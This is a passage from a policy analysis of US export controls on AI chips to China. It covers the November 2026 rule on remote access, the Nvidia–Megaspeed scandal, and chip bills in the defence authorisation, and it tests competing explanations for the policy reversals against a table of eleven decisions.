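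BIS can argue that its old advice concerned renting out computing, whereas the 2023 requirement concerned shipping chips. On that view, someone who exports chips mainly so that a Chinese company can use them is exporting them for that company. This is a reasonable reading of "for an entity", but it is hard to see how sellers could have known that BIS held it. Data centres that apply to continue serving a Chinese customer may also reveal an arrangement that BIS considers a past violation.

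WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the new rule. The limits on renting could therefore fail in court, and a statute would remove much of that risk.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS issued the rule in the name of its head, Jeffrey Kessler, but attributed it to the Treasury and the National Security Council in both the preamble and the press release. Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from a rule in this way and thought it might show that coordination between agencies had broken down, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*.

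The Treasury is not one of the four departments that vote on export licences, so its authorship of the policy shows that the decision was made outside the usual process. Commerce still had to issue the rule because the controls take legal effect through its regulations. The wording of the press release suggests that BIS wanted the public to know the policy was not its own.

An earlier dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, supports the same conclusion. US officials suspected Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China. According to Rupar (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television on 13 November that the Treasury, the Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put the company on the Entity List, "but Commerce has the pen".

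Bessent's complaint fits the listing committee's voting rules. Of the agencies he named, only State and Defense have a vote, so they needed Energy or Commerce for a majority. Trump said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the listing to avoid escalating tensions with China. If he did, Commerce was protecting the trade truce while the Treasury was pressing for tougher action, even though Bessent had publicly spoken for the truce.

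### What the Nvidia affair changed

The dispute became public because of a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang (Lau, Frame et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board brought him back on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so. Nvidia confirmed in a filing that the board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" (Freedom Bunker, *Jensen’s Back, And Congress Is Coming For Him*, 2026).

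The allegation that the former executive worked for Chinese intelligence is unproven, and Huang says he never believed it. The suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips has not been proven in court either, but the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on the day Huang returned. The Times also reported that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

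In November 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he conceded to the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. Huang also testified that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025 and that he himself had learned about this only later (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

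His concession was a general statement about smuggling, not an admission about Megaspeed, and it does not settle what Nvidia knew. But it removed one of the company's main arguments against tighter controls, that there was little need to track chips because they were not reaching China illegally.

Nvidia also changed its position. A trade group that included the company had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show US government auditors where the chips are. It also signalled that it was open to government limits on exports of its most advanced chips to US adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. At the hearing Huang agreed that the best chips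 should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, his bill to require this.

The scandal probably affected the timing of the November rule more than its content. Lawyers had been expecting a rule on remote access, and officials are unlikely to have written its 132 pages in the three days between Huang's resignation and its release. The scandal had more influence on the Megaspeed listing, since several departments had sought it for months without success. The largest effect was in Congress.

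### The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act

Under current law, the Commerce Department can loosen limits on AI chips without asking Congress, as it did for the H200. The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren support, would treat advanced chip sales more like arms sales by giving Congress a chance to block licences for countries such as China. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the aim as putting the controls into law so that a president could not bargain them away.

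The act would also prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that a revised text would make the ban permanent. Three days later Eastland reported that it would last at least 18 months. An 18-month ban could end in mid-2028, before Trump's term ends.

Trump has repeatedly said he opposes selling Blackwells to China, so the ban might change little in the short term. But he considered allowing a cut-down Blackwell in 2025, before officials blocked it, and a statutory ban would matter most if he returned to that idea during trade talks. The act also includes language on remote access, which would give limits like those in the November rule a firmer legal basis. Neither provision would stop licensed sales of the H200.

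The Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to curb smuggling. The original bill would have required advanced chips to have location verification and exporters to report diverted chips. The version in the defence bill would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring, according to Eastland. Inventory monitoring could be easier for companies, but how well it worked would depend on Commerce's rules.

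Location tracking cannot detect renting, because a chip in Johor that serves a customer in Beijing is still at the location listed in its paperwork. The Chip Security Act and the limits on remote access therefore complement each other, and neither can replace the other.

### How the bills reached the defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so lawmakers can use it to pass measures that might not pass alone. In July 2026 they moved to include the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking tools. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important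 Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. Similar lobbying had worked a year earlier, when Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act while negotiators were combining the House and Senate bills.

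After the scandal, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. Republicans also had a reason to act before January, when Democrats will take control of both chambers and could write their own terms. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve the three measures, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little, apart from the softer clause on servicing chipmaking tools.

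If the package becomes law, it will be the first time in this dispute that Congress has tightened the rules on chips and chipmaking tools together. It will also limit the executive branch's discretion over both, after a year in which the administration traded away or suspended several controls.

### What could still change

As of 5 December, the House and Senate had yet to pass the final defence bill, and its full text had not come out. Congress has approved a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one is likely to pass. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for such measures, put the chance of at least a couple passing at up to 65 percent. That estimate appeared on the day Scott gave his approval, which has since improved the odds.

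Trump could veto the bill, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign it with almost anything attached, because he wants the military spending. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee, expects enough votes to override a veto. Trump has continued to defend Huang, telling reporters on 4 December that he had seen "nothing criminal" at the hearing, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia faces only more scrutiny after CEO Jensen Huang's bruising week* (2026).

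Trump and Xi plan to meet in mid-December. Controls that BIS imposed by rule or letter are the easiest to trade away, as the software letters and the Affiliates Rule showed in 2025. Trump could ease the November rule without Congress, for example by approving licences generously, since BIS reviews applications case by case. He would find it harder to promise Blackwell chips or looser tool limits if Congress had already restricted both in a bill he needed to sign.

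The Senate Banking Committee wants Lutnick to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, a week after the new Congress takes office. Unless the two governments extend it again, the Affiliates Rule will return automatically, and China could reimpose the rare earth controls that it suspended in exchange. Data centres have until 17 February to obtain licences for their existing Chinese customers, so BIS will be deciding those applications soon after the truce is extended or lapses.

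## Why the policy kept changing: explanations tested against the record

Officials and analysts have offered five explanations for the reversals that can be tested against the record, because each implies which controls should have tightened or eased. Many observers instead attribute them to Donald Trump's temperament, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent US policy "inconsistent and mercurial". That description may be accurate, but it explains little, because an erratic president might have tightened or eased any control.

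Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the aim never changed and that enforcement has been slow. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying of the chip limits, "We just need them enforced." In *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026), he says Trump made clear that China should get nothing above the H100. The H200 is a better version of the H100, so on a strict reading Trump had already broken that rule by allowing H200 sales to China. If Bessent is right, every change to the controls should have closed a gap.

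One explanation is that Washington deliberately chose to allow chip sales to China while denying it chipmaking tools, to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. David Sacks and Jensen Huang argue for the sales. If this explanation is right, the record should show chip rules easing and tool rules tightening.

One explanation is that controls ease because the companies that lose sales push back. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument.

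**Rare earths.** In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026), a Georgetown University researcher argues that China's mineral controls "spooked" Washington into a technology détente. If this explains the policy changes, we would expect US officials to ease controls or hold back new ones whenever Chinese mineral supplies are at risk.

**Rivalry in Washington.** Policy depends on which department prevails. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes a standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry, while press reports stress the split between the Commerce Department and the rest of the cabinet.

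### Lost sales and the Cold War comparison

Bloomfield and Gordon, who teach law at Fordham and Vanderbilt, argue that the rules swing between strict and lax because export controls work like a tax on the companies that keep the United States ahead, and politicians find it hard to hurt those companies for long. They use this to explain why the most hawkish White House on trade in generations is more willing than President Biden was to sell China leading AI chips. During lax periods China stockpiles equipment and rents advanced chips, and the swings leave American companies without a stable market to plan their research around.

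One explanation is that controls were steadier for much of the Cold War because technology companies depended on the government. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 percent of American research and development, and business paid for 33 percent. By 2024 the federal share had fallen to 19 percent and the business share had risen to 75 percent. NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production. Federal purchases now make up less than 1 percent of sales at companies such as Micron, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Chinese orders made up more than 20 percent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. When Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the chief executives of Nvidia and Micron went with him.

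The comparison works for the 1950s and 1960s but less well after that. The Export Administration Act of 1969, passed nine years after the date of the 65 percent figure, loosened controls partly because American businesses wanted to sell to the Eastern Bloc, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, the body through which the United States and its allies coordinated Cold War controls, reports thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. Companies also complained of "light switch" diplomacy, because presidents turned controls on and off in response to Soviet behaviour. Presidents loosened controls then partly to improve relations with Moscow, which is more like Trump's truce with Xi Jinping than a change in who pays for research.

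Bloomfield and Gordon also call the Cold War effort largely successful. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* says there is little hard evidence either way, and quotes a CIA economist who recalled that the agency was "consistently bearish" about the controls.

### What the Federal Reserve researchers measured

To show how heavy the tax is, Bloomfield and Gordon cite a Federal Reserve finding that chip controls cut American companies' market value by more than $150 billion. The New York Fed study that matches this description, *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), puts the loss at $130 billion and does not examine chip rules as such. It covers 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS added to its restricted lists between 2010 and 2022, and compares each supplier's share price over the following 20 days with what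 its past relationship to the market predicted. The average shortfall was 2.5 percent, or $857 million a company, and multiplying by 156 gives roughly the published total.

The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent, but their capital investment did not fall significantly. The researchers interpret this as a sign that long-term opportunities had not changed much. The finding weakens the claim that controls reduce future innovation, although capital investment is not the same as research spending. The think tank R Street Institute uses the same figures to argue against the MATCH Act. They are an imperfect guide there too, because the bill restricts tools for a whole country, while the study covers listings of individual customers.

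The burden of export controls is probably growing. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

### Paying companies to accept controls

Bloomfield and Gordon want Congress to combine stricter controls with tax credits for the industries that lose sales. The credits would offset the effect of lost sales on research and give companies less reason to lobby for looser rules. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) also cites lost revenue but concludes that Washington should keep chip controls to a minimum.

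Bloomfield and Gordon address the objection that chip factories are already full, so a lost Chinese sale goes to another buyer. They accept this for the short run but reply that companies plan research around the size of their future market. Their reply is sound in general, and it applies well to toolmakers, which earned around 40 percent of their revenue in China in 2024. It applies less well to Nvidia, because Beijing has turned away most of the H200s that Washington approved. Bresnick reports that China has told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from domestic producers. A credit based on lost Chinese sales could therefore compensate Nvidia for sales that Beijing would have blocked anyway.

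The other objection is that the credits would be a handout to some of the world's richest companies for obeying the law. Bloomfield and Gordon concede that this is partly right, but reply that past research subsidies show how to reward extra research and not just profits. That answers the worry about waste, but it doesn't show that the credits would stop the lobbying. At $27,000 each, the chips that Commerce approved for China in six months were worth about $24 billion. A credit small enough to pass Congress might look minor beside that, and a company could take it and keep lobbying. The CHIPS Act of 2022 offers little evidence on this, because its manufacturing money went mainly to companies building fabs in the United States, such as TSMC and Intel.

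### Did the controls backfire?

If export controls strengthen China, that is a reason to loosen them apart from lobbying or leverage. In 2026, the Asia Society published opposing views on whether they do.

Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology policy, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls have backfired. He says every Chinese fab that cannot buy foreign tools becomes a testing ground for Chinese toolmakers, especially in memory, which does not need the most advanced lithography. He says the controls also pushed Beijing to build its own export regime for minerals, which he expects to constrain Washington for a decade. He would lift the memory controls altogether and move the definition of an advanced chip from 16/14nm to 3nm or 2nm.

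The Asia Society reply says this gets the problem "exactly backward". China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, so the controls did not create that ambition. They forced Chinese companies to use worse products during an AI boom. The AI developer Zhipu, for example, had to cap daily sign-ups for a coding service at 20 percent of their earlier level because its servers lacked the capacity. The author blames the leaks on weak enforcement and wants exporters to verify where their chips are.

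Triolo looks mostly at the growth of Chinese toolmakers, and the reply mostly at the present shortage of computing power. The controls could have caused both. The best evidence for Triolo's mechanism is *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, which compares goods covered by a 2007 US rule on military uses with goods that the rule narrowly left out. Chinese firms that lost access raised research spending by 49 percent and patenting by 41 percent. More patents do not mean that those firms caught up, though, and Chinese firms have not caught up in AI chips. Bresnick cites a report that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, with less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce.

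For chips, the evidence favours the reply, because Beijing is funding domestic production whether or not Nvidia can sell to China. Triolo's case is stronger for older tools and memory. His claim about minerals is only partly right. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes the December 2024 export ban on gallium and other minerals as retaliation for chip controls, but the rare earth controls of April 2025, which did far more harm, followed Trump's tariffs.

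### How much the rare earths explain

China's mineral restrictions before 2025 did not make Washington back down. China announced limits on graphite in October 2023, the same month BIS tightened its chip rules, according to CSIS. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule six weeks after the gallium ban. The 2025 rare earth controls had more effect, and The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits them with helping to make Washington back down.

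The leverage seems to have lasted. Fat Tail Daily's *Rare Earth Truce* (2026) reports that by some accounts China was meeting only about two-thirds of its commitments on rare earths, and that Bessent demanded on 6 November 2026 that it honour them immediately. The newsletter was recommending rare earth shares, so its account needs caution. Three days after Bessent's demand, the US government nevertheless extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. It could have let the rule return if it had been less worried about supplies.

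The November rule on rented computing is harder to explain this way. Washington tightened a control that mattered to Beijing, because the Institute for Progress had forecast that renting abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule violated the leaders' understandings, but on 24 November it extended its pause on the gallium ban. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* suggests that Xi wants calm before a party congress next year and prefers to settle disputes with Trump in person. American officials may have overestimated the danger of retaliation, although Beijing can still act when the truce expires in January.

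### Commerce against the rest of the cabinet

The most detailed account of the cabinet dispute is Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, which draws on six sources. Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, but Commerce did not carry it out. At the November meeting Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, all wanted to act. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that action "will start a trade war with China". Trump sided with the others, and Lutnick offered to "develop some options". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

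Ten days later the rule on rented computing came out. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) calls the rule a defeat for Lutnick. By then Republicans had lost the midterm elections and the Nvidia scandal had broken, so the hawks had gained influence for reasons unrelated to chips.

This dispute explains the delay well, but it explains the direction of policy less well, because the two sides were arguing over China's leverage and how it would react. Rivalry decided which side won that argument. Trump also worried about China's reaction, telling reporters that "you could have a blow-up with China", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*.

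Congress was much less divided. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reports that members of both parties sought records or testimony about the licences after the scandal. Esposito and Sergi see Congress tightening controls while the administration loosens them, but the administration was also divided internally. It withdrew a draft rule on global chip sales in February 2026, which a former official took as a sign of unresolved divisions.

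### Eleven decisions

The table applies each explanation mechanically. "Ease" includes leaving a gap open, and a dash means the explanation gives no clear forecast. The table gives forecasts for selling chips while denying tools only from 2025, when officials began to argue for it, and for rivalry only where reports show who was on each side.

| Decision | Steady aim | Sell chips, deny tools | Lost sales | Rare earths | Rivalry | What happened |
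|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua listed, Oct 2018 | Tighten | – | – | – | – | Tightened |
| SMIC listed, Dec 2020 | Tighten | – | Ease | – | – | Tightened, with weak wording |
| Country-wide chip and tool rules, Oct 2022 | Tighten | – | Ease | – | – | Tightened |
| H20 licence requirement, Apr 2025 | Tighten | Ease | Ease | Ease | – | Tightened |
| Design-software limits, Jul 2025 | Tighten | Tighten | Ease | Ease | – | Eased |
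| H20 sales, Jul 2025 | Tighten | Ease | Ease | Ease | – | Eased |
| Exemptions for foreign-owned fabs, Aug 2025 | Tighten | Tighten | – | – | – | Tightened |
| Affiliates Rule, Nov 2025 | Tighten | Tighten | Ease | Ease | – | Eased |
| H200 sales, Jan 2026 | Tighten | Ease | Ease | – | Compromise | Eased, with Blackwell still barred |
| Hua Hong letters, Apr 2026 | Tighten | Tighten | Ease | Ease | – | Tightened |
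| Rented computing, Nov 2026 | Tighten | Ease | Ease | Ease | Delay | Tightened after months of delay |

The lost-sales explanation does not clearly predict US policy toward Jinhua or the foreign-owned fabs, because Micron stood to gain from controls while American toolmakers stood to lose. The rare-earths explanation does not clearly predict policy on the H200, because officials named no Chinese concession in return for allowing exports and Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips.

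Bessent's explanation matches all seven cases of tightening and none of the four cases of easing, the same score as predicting "tighten" every time. The lost-sales explanation matches every case of easing but misses all five cases of tightening for which it gives a forecast. It also doesn't easily explain who got relief. The American toolmakers depended heavily on China, yet BIS kept restricting them while Nvidia won two large concessions. Huang had direct access to Trump, and he could present sales as a way to weaken Huawei.

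The explanation that Washington sells chips but denies tools to keep China dependent matches the record on four of its eight forecasts, and the explanation based on China's rare earths leverage matches on three of six. The dependence explanation fits the H200 and Hua Hong decisions, while the rare earths explanation fits the software and Affiliates Rule decisions, in which officials gave up limits on Chinese chipmaking during trade talks. The two make opposite forecasts for Hua Hong and the Affiliates Rule, so combining them requires a reason why China's leverage worked in one case and not the other. The difference may be publicity, since BIS sent the Hua Hong letters privately, whereas the Affiliates Rule was a public measure whose suspension Beijing could demand in return for pausing its own measures. Nobody has confirmed this.

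Both predictions of the rivalry explanation were correct, but the explanation benefits from hindsight because the reports of who wanted what came out alongside or after the decisions.

Three decisions fit none of the explanations well:

- **The H20 ban of April 2025.** Only the steady aim forecasts it, and that explanation can't account for the reversal three months later. Officials later claimed that the ban had been leverage all along. That would be a sixth explanation, in which Washington creates controls in order to trade them, and it would also fit the software letters.
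- **The government's share of sales.** No explanation forecasts the 15 percent payment on the H20 or the 25 percent tariff on the H200. A charge reduces what Nvidia earns and makes American chips less attractive beside Huawei's, so the likeliest motive is revenue.
- **Two decisions in one week of November 2026.** Fear of losing rare earths fits the longer suspension of the Affiliates Rule but not the limits on rented computing that followed six days later. The scandal had strengthened the officials who wanted limits on renting, but it doesn't explain why they left the Affiliates Rule suspended.

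The November rule also did not signal a return to denying China all advanced chips. Five days after it came out, Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He had won his dispute with Lutnick over diversion and renting and was content to let the licensed sales stand.
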